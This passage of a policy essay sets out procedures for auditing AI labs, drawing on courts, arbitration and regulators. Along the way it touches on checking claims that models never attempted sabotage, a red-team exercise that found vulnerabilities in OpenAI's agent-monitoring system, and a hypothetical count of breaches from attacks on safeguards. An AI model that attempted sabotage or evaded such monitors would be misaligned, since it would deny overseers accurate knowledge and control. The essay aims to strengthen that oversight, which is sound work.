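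METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". But without METR's right to disclose the redactions, the benchmark trend would have looked like the whole case, and a critic who found a flaw in the trend could reasonably have dismissed the conclusion.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, has since asked Anthropic for the full report. He made the request on 27 November, and the company declined on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that a reason for withholding something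 from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee.

### Are the labs' reasons good enough?

Anthropic's general reasons for secrecy are that some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It justified the November redactions by saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a legitimate safety concern if faster AI progress is dangerous, because publishing information that helped rivals speed up would then do harm. But the same information is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, so an outsider can't tell whether safety or commercial interest motivated any particular redaction.

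The risk of helping competitors is a strong reason to withhold a description of a training method, but a weaker reason to withhold a summary figure. A competitor couldn't match a lab's progress just by knowing that its algorithms now improve three times as fast as before. Anthropic could answer that rivals would learn even from a summary which lines of research are working. That may be true of a figure for one stage of training, but it is less plausible for a single figure covering the whole company.

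Cotra, by contrast, argues for open evidence, particularly because nobody can develop safety standards from judgments whose basis is hidden. The next auditor also can't learn much from METR's work, and will have to start almost from nothing.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible. It lists three things that evaluators may need to withhold: dangerous data, methods of attack, and test questions that a model might later train on. Commercial secrets aren't on the list, but the guidance is written for evaluators and doesn't cover a lab's interests in protecting its own research.

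The same guidance suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. This seems the best way to handle redactions like those in November. The public would get the conclusions with rounded figures, while a small group outside the lab and the auditor would read everything and report whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Byrne's second request is close to this. Anthropic's fear of leaks would be reasonable if it had to send copies to a committee of politicians, but it could instead invite them to read the report in a supervised room.

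Auditors have already solved much of the security problem. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. Other readers could follow similar rules. Such rules make it safer for a lab to share evidence, but they don't help readers who never see it.

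An agreement can also set a date when confidentiality ends. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time in AI, and a lab could call almost anything a trade secret. For figures about the pace of progress, six or twelve months would be better, because the figures lose commercial value quickly but remain useful for checking whether the auditor was right.

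Anthropic had a better process for its own redactions in 2025. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) withheld commercial information only where it saw no "commensurate public benefit" in publishing it, and asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) confirms that Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* says that METR could also request information from many parts of the company. A lab has a reason to redact less when a reviewer can object to its redactions, even if the reviewer can't overrule them.

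A lab can avoid this check by leaving evidence out of its report instead of redacting it. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on internal evidence that it only summarised. It contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. The agreement should cover omissions as well as redactions by requiring the lab to list the unpublished evidence behind each claim.

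### When the lab refuses access

Labs sometimes refuse access altogether. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get new models from either company. Yet on 3 December a British minister told Parliament that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, 2026, *USA*). Both accounts could be true, since the minister's answer doesn't name any models. A public list of which models AISI had tested and which ones labs had withheld would clear this up.

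How much a refusal should count against a lab depends on how often labs with nothing to hide also refuse. Suppose half of all labs have records that would contradict their claim, and 80% of those labs refuse to show them. If only 30% of the other labs refuse, 73% of refusals come from labs with something to hide, so a refusal is a real warning. If 70% of the other labs refuse, the figure is 53%, and the auditor learns almost nothing from a refusal.

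At present, labs often refuse to share evidence for ordinary commercial reasons, so auditors shouldn't treat a refusal as evidence of wrongdoing. But if a refusal had no consequence, a lab with bad records would always do better to refuse. The auditor should therefore treat the facts as unknown and the claim as unproven. If a lab claims that its models never attempted sabotage but withholds the logs, the auditor reports that it doesn't know whether the models did. The lab then can't cite the audit in support of the claim, and must take whatever precautions the agreement requires for an unproven claim.

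There should be one exception. If the auditor suspects that the lab has broken a promise, and only the lab's records could settle whether it did, treating withheld records as unknown would let the lab block every such accusation. The agreement could allow the auditor to draw a conclusion against the lab if the lab withholds the records without giving a reason from an agreed list and also refuses a less revealing alternative, such as letting the auditor read them on site. The more often honest labs can accept such an alternative, the more strongly a refusal counts as evidence against the lab.

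Labs could object that an auditor might ask for something too sensitive to share just to make a claim fail. To prevent this, the two sides should agree before the audit begins on a list of the evidence each claim needs. If the lab refuses to provide something on the list, the claim is unproven. If it refuses a later request, the auditor reports the refusal and how it limits the findings, but the claim doesn't automatically fail.

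The lab and the auditor have to agree on all of this at the start because a refusal is hard to interpret once the work is under way. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been confidentiality, a lack of staff time or an embarrassing answer. If they had agreed on a list in August, Anthropic would have known the consequences of cancelling, and readers would have known that any claim about its spending on safety was unproven.

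## Timetables, expert meetings and a neutral decision-maker

Courts control the evidence and the timetable before a trial so that neither side can surprise the other. A lab and an auditor can copy most of these procedures in a contract of a few pages, but finding a substitute for the judge is harder.

### A meeting before anyone asks for evidence

In a US federal lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over evidence, a process called discovery. Rule 26(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the parties to meet, and with few exceptions neither can demand evidence until they have. They discuss what evidence they will need, whether to collect it in phases, and how to prevent its deletion. They then send the court a joint plan and report, and the judge issues a scheduling order. *General Order*, by Smith, a federal judge, describes this sequence.

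The parties don't have to agree on everything in the plan. For example, each side must normally disclose some basic information, such as the names of its witnesses, within 14 days of the meeting. A party that thinks this is inappropriate must object at the meeting and write the objection into the plan, according to Thomson Reuters' *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* (2022). The judge then decides what the party must disclose and when.

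A lab and an auditor could hold the same meeting about two weeks before access begins. Where they disagree, the plan should state both positions, such as the lab offering 10 days with the model and the auditor asking for 20, so that the neutral decision-maker can choose between them quickly. They should also agree on which records the lab must keep. A lab that routinely deletes transcripts after 30 days could unintentionally destroy the evidence for a claim about internal use while the audit is under way.

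### Letting the experts talk without their clients

English courts have a good way of finding out what opposing experts disagree about. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the side that pays. The judge can order the experts to meet and then write a joint statement of where they agree, where they disagree, and why. The statement should also list anything that might resolve the disagreements, such as another measurement.

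The rules protect experts who change their minds. The parties and their lawyers normally stay out of the meeting, and experts don't need their clients' permission to sign the statement. Unless the parties agree otherwise, nobody can mention at trial what the experts said in the meeting, so an expert can try out a concession without having it quoted later. An agreement between the experts binds the parties only if the parties have said it will, but a party that contradicts its own expert will have trouble persuading a judge.

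For an audit, one technical person from each side could meet after the pilot results and again before the auditor drafts its report. In August, METR and Anthropic could probably have signed a statement that one indicator was 1.97 and that the true figure might be above two. They would then have disagreed only about the public wording.

The lab's expert will usually be an employee, who owes no duty to a court and may face pressure from a manager over the outcome of the meeting. The agreement should therefore state that the experts sign their own opinions and that the lab may not penalise anyone for what they sign. This won't remove the pressure, but the employee can cite the agreement when resisting it.

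An English judge can also order the parties to share one expert, called a single joint expert. Each side can send the expert instructions, with a copy to the other side, and ask written questions about the expert's report. Sharing an expert is cheaper than hiring two and works well when any competent expert would reach the same answer. In an audit, a joint expert could check whether the model's fingerprint matches the registered one, or whether the lab's computing logs show earlier runs of the test.

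A joint expert is a poor choice for questions such as whether an alignment assessment is sensitive enough. Researchers disagree about how to measure sensitivity, so the choice of expert largely determines the answer. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held that a party with good reason to be dissatisfied with a joint report may be allowed its own expert. An audit agreement could similarly let each side pay for one second opinion.

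### One row for each request

In international arbitration, the parties take their dispute to a private tribunal instead of a court. They often argue over requests for documents in a shared table called a Redfern schedule. Each request gets a row, the two sides fill in their arguments, and the tribunal writes its ruling in the last column. The International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many tribunals follow, require each request to be narrow and to explain why the documents matter to the outcome.

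Here is how two rows might look in an audit:

| Auditor's request and reason | Lab's objection | Auditor's reply | Neutral's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of all internal runs that set off a monitor from June to August, to check the claim that no model attempted sabotage | There are 40,000, and many reveal unreleased research | A random 400 would do, and we can read them on site | Allowed: the neutral draws 400, and the auditor reads them on site within five days |
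| All staff messages about the model, which may contain unreported concerns | Far too broad | None | Refused, but the auditor may ask again with names and dates |

The exchange in the top row gives the auditor nearly everything it needs. If 1% of the 40,000 transcripts contained an attempt at sabotage, a random sample of 400 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one. The lab discloses only one in a hundred of its transcripts. Without a column for the reply, the auditor might have been left asking for every transcript and the lab offering none.

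If a document is too sensitive even for the tribunal to read, the association's rules also let the tribunal appoint an independent expert, bound to secrecy, to read it and report on whether the objection is justified. An expert could have checked whether the text removed in each of Anthropic's November redactions would have helped its competitors.

### Three million emails

The US lawsuit *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis* shows that two sides can settle much about a search for evidence in advance and still fight over it. Five women accused the advertising group Publicis and its US public relations subsidiary, MSL, of discriminating against female staff in pay and promotion. The evidence was somewhere in about three million emails. MSL proposed to find it by predictive coding, in which senior lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant and software learns from their choices to rank the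 rest.

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012), written by magistrate judge Andrew Peck, appears to be the first ruling in which a court approved this kind of search. Both sides had already accepted the method, and the plaintiffs' consultants called themselves "big proponents" of it. The two sides still needed three hearings and twelve weeks to get from the first conference before Peck to a ruling on how MSL should use it. Transluce's whole assessment at OpenAI took half that time.

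The protocol had six main steps:

1. MSL's lawyers review a random sample of 2,399 emails to estimate how many of the three million are relevant.
2. They add documents that they find with keywords, including 4,000 from searches that the plaintiffs suggested. The software trains on all of these.
3. The software suggests more documents. The lawyers check at least 500, correct its mistakes and run it again, for up to seven rounds. They may stop early if a round changes the number of documents predicted to be relevant by less than 5% and finds no new highly relevant ones.
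4. They review another random 2,399 from the documents that the software rejected.
5. The plaintiffs have five days to object to the results. MSL doesn't have to start its final review until the two sides or the court have dealt with any objections.
6. The lawyers review everything that the software still predicts is relevant, and hand over what they confirm.

The sample size of 2,399 comes from a standard formula. For 95% confidence and a margin of 2 percentage points either way, the sample must contain 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02², or 2,401, documents. The 0.5 is the most cautious guess at the share of relevant documents, and adjusting for a collection of three million reduces the sample to 2,399.

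MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs every document its lawyers reviewed along the way, including irrelevant ones, unless it was legally privileged. Peck wrote that this openness made the method easier to approve. The plaintiffs could catch a wrongly marked document while the software could still learn from the correction. An auditor would learn more from the transcripts a lab's monitor had cleared than from a list of those it had flagged.

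Peck had to rule on several points that the two sides couldn't settle:

- **Where to stop.** MSL wanted to review only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents. At $5 each this would cost $200,000, on top of the roughly $350,000 it had already spent or expected to spend. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents ranked lower.
- **Whose emails to search.** The two sides had agreed on 30 people for the first phase. The plaintiffs also wanted seven men whose jobs they could compare with their own, and MSL's chief executive in France. Peck left all eight out of that phase, partly because the plaintiffs could question the men directly.
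- **When the system was ready.** Peck accepted seven rounds of training but said he might order more if the software was still "doing weird things" at the end.

On 17 February 2012 the two sides filed the protocol, including a paragraph in which the plaintiffs objected to it "in its entirety". Five days later the plaintiffs filed formal objections, arguing that the method would excuse MSL's lawyers from certifying that they had handed over everything. Peck replied that the rules require no such certificate for discovery, and that no lawyer could honestly sign one for three million emails. The plaintiffs also wanted MSL to meet the test for scientific evidence at trial. Peck answered that this test governs what a jury may hear, not how a party searches its own files.

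Their best objection was that the protocol didn't say how many relevant documents could turn up in the final sample of rejects before the search counted as a failure. They wrote that leaving this open was "simply kicking the can down the road". Peck thought it was too early to decide. One "smoking gun" among the rejects might mean retraining the software, while several documents that repeated known facts might not matter.

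The missing number mattered because even a small share of relevant documents among the rejects could mean the search had missed many of them. Suppose MSL had kept the top 40,000 documents, and 24 of the 2,399 sampled rejects, or 1%, had turned out to be relevant. One percent of the remaining 2.96 million documents is 29,600, so even if all 40,000 kept documents were relevant, the search would have found only 57% of the relevant documents. Allowing for chance in the sample, the number missed could be between about 19,000 and 44,000.

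Peck was right that a count alone would make a bad rule, but the parties could have agreed on a better one. For example, they could have agreed that any highly relevant document among the rejects would trigger another round, and that more than five ordinary relevant ones would bring both sides back to court. Peck could wait because he was supervising the case and could rule when the results arrived. An audit without a standing neutral decision-maker has nobody to do that, so the two sides should agree on the number before they see the results.

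In April 2012 the district judge, Andrew Carter, upheld Peck's decision. The plaintiffs had by then asked Peck to step down, partly because he had publicly promoted predictive coding, and he refused. He had published an article in favour of it in October 2011 and mentioned the article at the first hearing. A lab and an auditor should read what a proposed neutral has written before appointing them. In a field this small, almost every qualified person will have published an opinion on something in dispute, so the lab and auditor should ask each candidate for a list of those opinions and raise any objection within a few days.

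### Fitting the steps into six weeks

Courts can extend a deadline by months, but a lab with a launch date usually can't. A six-week audit might run like this:

| When | Step | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before access | Planning meeting; the lab stops deleting relevant records | The neutral chooses between the two versions within three working days |
| Week 1 | The auditor sends its schedule of requests; the lab answers each row | The neutral rules within three working days |
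| Week 2 | Pilot tests; experts meet | The joint statement records the dispute and what would settle it |
| Week 3 | Last agreed changes to the tests; final runs begin | The registered version stands unless the neutral changes it |
| Week 5 | Experts meet again; the auditor sends the lab a draft | The lab has five working days to correct errors of fact |
| Week 6 | The auditor publishes | The report gives both positions and the neutral's ruling |

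The short deadlines work only if the neutral decision-maker has already read the plan and set aside time. Technical staff should attend the hearings, as both sides' search consultants did in Peck's court, because they can often clear up a question much faster than lawyers can.

### Who should decide?

In the Transluce pilot, a disagreement can go to OpenAI's executives and then to a board committee. They may be fair, but they work for one side. A lab and an auditor could instead agree to send disputes to a standards body, a regulator or a panel that both sides choose.

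A panel is the quickest to set up. As is common in arbitration, each side names one member and those two choose a chair. The agreement should name an institution to appoint any member not chosen within a week, because otherwise a lab could stall by rejecting every candidate. The panel could rule on requests for evidence, broken tasks, proposed changes and redactions, and on whether the report's wording goes beyond the evidence. It shouldn't decide how dangerous the model is, because the auditor was hired to judge that and would do it better than a panel that had read the file for three days.

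A large lab will need a panel for every major model, while a particular auditor may appear before one only once. Panel members who hope for more work therefore have some reason to favor the lab. Paying them from a fund that the lab fills before the audit would help keep them independent, as would having an outside institution choose the chair every time.

A panel has only the powers its contract gives it. If the contract makes the panel's decisions binding arbitration awards, courts in most countries will enforce them under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty. Enforcement could take months, though, so for most disputes it would be better to have a penalty that needs no further cooperation from the lab, such as treating a claim as unproven if the lab hasn't obeyed a ruling within five days.

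A standards body would write rules for all audits. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that labs can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A standards body would suit questions that come up in every audit, such as how to score a run in which the model cheated. But it would be too slow to rule on a request for transcripts that needs an answer within a week, and if it can only discipline auditors, it has no power over a lab that refuses a request.

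A regulator can compel the lab, which neither of the others can do alone. But it will rarely have time for small disputes, and it may be pursuing its own case against the lab. The best arrangement is probably a panel that decides quickly under common standards, backed by a regulator if the lab defies the panel's decision.

### What regulators can do in late 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the office can evaluate a model to investigate Europe-wide risks, or to check whether a company is complying when the documents it has collected are not enough to tell. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. The office may first hold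 a "structured dialogue", roughly a planning meeting, with the company about its internal tests and safeguards, but it does not have to.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) supplies the details, and several of them would improve a voluntary agreement:

- **Access.** The Commission must specify the tools, conditions and deadline. It can ask for the model's weights and for everything that employees can use.
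- **Logging.** It can make the lab switch off logs that would record its tests, which helps keep the questions secret.
- **Experts.** It must consider contracts that an expert had with any AI company over at least the previous 12 months. The lab can object with reasons, but the Commission may remove an expert on that ground only if the lab "manifestly and unequivocally" proves its case.
- **Reply.** Before any fine, the lab gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives later.
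- **Secrets.** The lab's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the Commission's whole file without redactions, but may not tell the lab what they read.

The last rule protects companies under investigation, but an audit agreement could set similar terms for any outsiders who check a lab's redactions.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a lab with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

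It is less clear how often the Commission will use all this. McNeil (2026) reported that the new enforcement team had 38 people. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts, appointed for two years, whom the team can call on. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

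The AI Office does not settle disputes between a lab and its auditor. An auditor who thinks a lab has broken the AI Act can use the public complaint tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but the office will then set its own questions and timetable. Most disputes over an audit, such as whether to count a refusal as a failure, don't involve a breach of the law.

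US states have concentrated on making labs disclose more. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises the laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported that Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also requires large AI companies to have independent audits every year. In September, California's governor signed laws that create a framework for "independent verification organizations" and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

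A yearly audit requirement makes it harder for a lab to drop auditors altogether, and a registry could help people find out who is auditing whom. But a legal duty to have an audit doesn't by itself determine which tests the auditor may run or resolve disputes about the results. For now, labs and auditors in the US should assume they have to name their own neutral decision-maker.

### Is an auditor the lab can dismiss any check at all?

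Gyges thinks embedding METR at Anthropic is no real check, mainly because METR isn't independent. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. It also accepts free tokens from labs, which are the main thing labs sell. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

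The other objections are about size and power. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. The objection Gyges ranks last is that METR can stay at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic lets it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them, and Gyges expects this to affect how they behave even if nobody makes a threat.

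METR similarly wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described that early work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight, and said all of it was done under a non-disclosure agreement.

But METR has since published findings that must have been unwelcome to labs. In November it found that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company said they hadn't reached. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Both labs could have refused the access this work required. Labs also have a reason not to throw an auditor out, because journalists, customers and regulators would ask what the auditor had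 found.

A lab has reason to end an auditor's access only when it expects a finding to hurt it more than the scandal of dismissing the auditor would. An auditor with revocable access can therefore still report moderately bad news, such as a disputed threshold or a monitor that misses some of what it should catch. The arrangement is least reliable for the worst news, such as that a lab has kept its own board from seeing evidence of sabotage. METR's recent reports show that it will criticise labs, but they can't show what would happen in a case like that.

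Gyges is right if a check means the power to stop a lab. But if it means a source of information that the lab doesn't fully control, METR is already a partial check. The objection that METR is too small is weaker, because the EU's enforcement team has about as many people and has to watch every company. The EU team differs from METR in having the law behind it.

A contract can make it harder for a lab to dismiss its auditor. It could require the lab to give 30 days' notice, keep access open during that time, and publish its reasons. After dismissal, the auditor would keep the right to publish what it had already found, and the lab could no longer cite the auditor's earlier favourable reports. Gyges suggests also giving auditors legally enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. If a lab objected to even a notice period, the auditor would learn something useful about the lab before starting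 work.

### What courts have that audits lack

Peck could order MSL to search more people's emails or keep training its software, and MSL could not leave the case because it disliked the answer. Courts can also make witnesses testify under oath, and punish those who lie. In a voluntary audit, an employee who doesn't want to talk can usually decline, and a false answer may have no worse consequence than a breach of contract. (It could be more serious if the lab repeats the answer to investors or regulators.)

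Some of a court's tools don't depend on the power of the state. Peck notes that a party that fails to make its initial disclosures faces "virtually automatic preclusion", which means it can't use the undisclosed evidence later. A contract can include the same rule, so that a lab that doesn't show the auditor an internal study by the deadline can't use the study afterwards to rebut the report. The contract can also allow one quick appeal, limited to whether the neutral decision-maker followed the procedure.

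Courts also explain their decisions in public. Peck attached the protocol to his 26-page opinion, so other lawyers could copy the sample sizes or learn from the plaintiffs' objections to them. When a lab and an auditor settle a dispute in private, the next lab and auditor can't learn from it. A neutral decision-maker could publish each ruling with confidential details removed. Even a dozen rulings on questions like refusals, cheating and missing logs would give later drafters examples to work from.

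## Late objections, honest and strategic

Late objections are challenges that a party first raises after the agreed deadline or after it knows the results. A lab might find fault with the scoring after learning that its safeguards failed, or an auditor might find fault with the attacks after learning that the safeguards passed. A neutral decision-maker will soon have to rule on such an objection. Late objections are often correct, but they can still ruin a test because neither side looks hard for errors in a result it likes.

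### What selective objection does to a test

Suppose a test fails 95% of unsafe systems and, by mistake, 5% of safe ones. Labs object to every failure, and the neutral changes 40% of the failures to passes. The test then catches only 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%, of unsafe systems, and the share that passes rises from 5% to 43%.

| | No objections | 40% of failures become passes | 40% of failures lead to one new test |
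|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems that fail | 95% | 57% | 93% |
| Safe systems that fail | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| How far a pass shifts the odds towards safety | 19 times | 2.3 times | 14 times |

A failure that survives an objection is as strong evidence of an unsafe system as before, since unsafe systems are still 19 times as likely as safe ones to end up with one. Passes, however, have lost most of their value as evidence of safety. If readers can't tell which passes followed an objection, they will also have less reason to trust passes from labs that never objected.

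The last column shows a cheap way to prevent most of the damage. If a successful objection leads to a new test and not to a pass, the catch rate falls by only two points. (This assumes that the second test is as good as the first and independent of it.)

A lab can raise late objections in good faith. Almost any test has flaws, and a motivated reader with a few hundred transcripts will find some. If 40% of failures contain a real flaw, a similar share of passes may contain one too, but the lab has no reason to check them.

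Auditors can distort a test in the opposite direction. Suppose a safe system passes, but an unconvinced auditor runs ten more tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An auditor who publishes only the alarming result makes it look like much stronger evidence than it is, as a medical researcher does by switching outcomes after seeing the data.

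The auditor can fix this by making each extra test stricter. If each has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm across all ten is about 5%. Alternatively, the auditor can repeat any test that raises an alarm and report a problem only if the alarm recurs, which brings the chance down to about 2.5%. Either way, it should say how many tests it ran.

### The lab challenges fourteen breaches

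In the invented audit, the lab and the auditor agreed to run 530 attacks on a model's safeguards. Nine breaches or fewer is a pass, 13 or more is a fail, and 10 to 12 leads to a second batch. The first batch produces 14 breaches.

The lab's staff read those 14 transcripts and object to six. In each of the six, the model repeated the attacker's request while refusing it, and the scoring software wrongly counted the repetition as help. The auditor reads the six and agrees. Removing them leaves eight breaches, so the lab asks for a pass.

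But nobody has read the other 516 transcripts. The software was wrong about six of the attempts it flagged, so it may also have missed some real breaches. The neutral therefore orders a blind review of all 530:

1. The two sides agree on a general rule for the disputed kind of reply, such as "repeating a request is not a breach unless the model adds usable information".
2. A clerk removes the software's scores and both sides' comments, and shuffles the transcripts.
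3. Two reviewers mark every transcript separately, without knowing the first count or which attempts the lab challenged.
4. A third reviewer settles the cases on which they differ.
5. The clerk adds up the breaches only after the reviewers have finished all 530.

The reviewers confirm the six errors. They also find four breaches that the software missed, in which the model began with a refusal but answered later in the same response. The correct count is 8 + 4, or 12, which is in the grey zone. The lab has to treat its safeguards as inadequate while the testers run 530 new attacks. The reviewers score this second batch in the same way and find 11 breaches, and the system fails.

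The lab's objection was still worth making, because it turned an outright failure into a second chance. But stopping at the evidence the lab had an interest in finding would have been a mistake, because the software had missed four real breaches. Those were less than 1% of the 516 attempts it had cleared, but a third of all the real breaches.

If a lab could always have six breaches struck out, and nobody looked for missed ones, a system could pass with as many as 15 breaches. A system at the dangerous level, where 3% of attacks succeed, would then pass at once about 48% of the time, compared with 4.3% under the original rule.

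At five minutes per transcript, two reviewers need about 88 hours between them to read everything. Reading only the 14 flagged attempts and a random 130 of the others would take about a quarter as long, but the sample would have had a 31% chance of missing all four hidden breaches. The full review is worth the time when a few attempts can change the verdict.

### How courts decide whether an objection is too late

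In this example, the lab couldn't have seen the errors before the final run. If the software had made the same errors in the pilot, and the lab had noticed and kept quiet, the neutral would have reason to be less patient with its objection. Courts have several tests for cases like this.

US federal courts become stricter about changes as the trial approaches. *28 USC Appendix Rule 16*, on OpenJurist, lets a judge change the schedule only for "good cause", which usually requires that the party couldn't have met the date even by working diligently. After the final pretrial conference, the judge may change the trial plan only "to prevent manifest injustice".

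Under Rule 37, a party can't use evidence it should have disclosed earlier unless the failure was "substantially justified or is harmless". In a ruling published by U.S. Courts, in a case against the railway company BNSF, the judge considered four factors: whether the evidence surprised or harmed the other side, whether that side could repair the harm, whether the evidence would disrupt the trial, and whether the late party acted in bad faith. An audit's neutral could decide the first three from the timetable. Bad faith is much harder to judge, and a good procedure shouldn't depend on it.

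*Petrone v. Werner Enterprises Order* (2023) concerns plaintiffs who submitted another expert report after their deadline, once the defendants had exposed flaws in the earlier one. Judge Strom found that nothing had stopped the expert from noticing the flaws in time. He reasoned that the plaintiffs could not use the defendants' efforts "to hone the methodology", and that the delay was neither justified nor harmless.

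That reasoning is fair between two parties in a lawsuit, but it suits audits less well, because the public benefits when a lab exposes a weakness in an auditor's test and the auditor fixes it. The auditor should be able to run the new version as long as it registers the changes first and publishes the results of both versions.

The English Court of Appeal's *Denton v. TH White Limited* (2014) gives judges three questions to ask when a party has missed a deadline:

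1. How serious or significant was the breach?
2. Why did it happen?
3. What would be just in all the circumstances, giving particular weight to efficient litigation and to compliance with the rules?

The Dentons were farmers who sued over the design and construction of a milking parlour. Both sides had served their witness statements by July 2012. Also in 2012, the farmers' own expert complained that the cows had too little space, but the farmers never added this to their claim. In August 2013 they changed the spacing, and the cows gave much more milk. The farmers then served six new statements in late November and December, weeks before a ten-day trial due to start on 13 January 2014. The judge allowed the statements and postponed the trial.

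The Court of Appeal called that decision "plainly wrong". The improvement in milk yield was new, but the farmers had known about the spacing since 2012 and could have tested it much sooner. An auditor who doubts a harness in the first week but doesn't produce an experiment about it until the sixth is in the same position, because the auditor could have tested that doubt sooner.

The court dealt with two other cases at the same time, and thought the judges in both had been too harsh. In one, a company had sent a cheque for court fees on the day they were due, and the cheque had gone missing. In the other, a party had filed a budget 45 minutes late. Many judges had read an earlier ruling, *Mitchell*, to mean that the penalty must stand for any non-trivial breach without a good excuse. Lawyers had responded by refusing each other short extensions and fighting over minor lapses. The court warned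 that it would impose heavy costs on parties who exploited an opponent's small mistake, and told judges not to set unrealistic timetables.

Two of the three judges gave particular weight to efficiency and compliance. The third, Lord Justice Jackson, disagreed and accepted the Bar Council's view that they should have "a seat at the table, not the top seats". His view seems better for audits. Customers and regulators rely on the result and had no part in the delay, so accuracy should usually matter more to them than enforcing deadlines. But if the neutral excuses every delay, the parties will soon stop meeting deadlines.

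Arbitrators use a simpler test, set out in Article 4 of the Model Law on arbitration from the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2008). A party loses the right to object if it knows that the other side or the tribunal has broken an agreed procedure but carries on without objecting promptly. The article covers only rules that the parties were free to change, so nobody can lose a basic legal protection this way.

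The United Nations' 1985 drafting record explains two choices that an audit agreement also has to make. The draft had covered a party that "ought to have known" of the problem, but the commission removed those words because they might create more problems than they solved. It also chose "without undue delay" over a fixed number of days because no period would suit every case. An audit has a known timetable, so a fixed period works better. Proving what a lab knew is harder, because one engineer may have noticed a fault that the people running the audit never heard about. The agreement could treat both sides as knowing whatever is in the pilot transcripts they received.

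Here is how the four tests would probably apply to the lab's complaint about the scoring:

| Test | May the lab object if it noticed the error in the pilot? | May it object if the error first appeared in the final run? |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 16 | No, because a diligent lab would have spoken up | Yes |
| US Rule 37 | Only if the delay does no harm | Yes |
| *Denton* | Probably not, unless a review is quick and delays nothing | Yes, if it acts promptly |
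| Model Law, Article 4 | No, because it knew and carried on | Yes, if it acts without undue delay |

The tests treat an honest late discovery the same way and differ mainly on whether to excuse a lab that stayed silent. An audit agreement should be a little more forgiving than Article 4. If the scoring software can't distinguish a refusal from an answer, the count is wrong no matter who kept quiet, and publishing it would mislead everyone else. The neutral can order the review and make the silent party pay for it.

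### When a regulator binds itself

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes agreements that limit its own late objections. Before a decisive trial starts, a company can submit a complete plan and ask the agency to approve the design, as FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) explains. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. The agreement covers critical elements, including which patients may enter, the dose, the endpoint (the outcome that decides whether the drug worked) and the analysis. It doesn't cover every detail or guarantee approval of the drug.

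Once the trial has begun, the agreement can change in only two ways. The company can consent in writing, or the head of the FDA's reviewing division can decide that a major scientific problem has come to light since testing began, and that it bears directly on whether the drug is safe or works. The guidance gives these examples:

- New data cast doubt on whether the endpoint matters to patients.
- The drug, or others of its type, may be unsafe.
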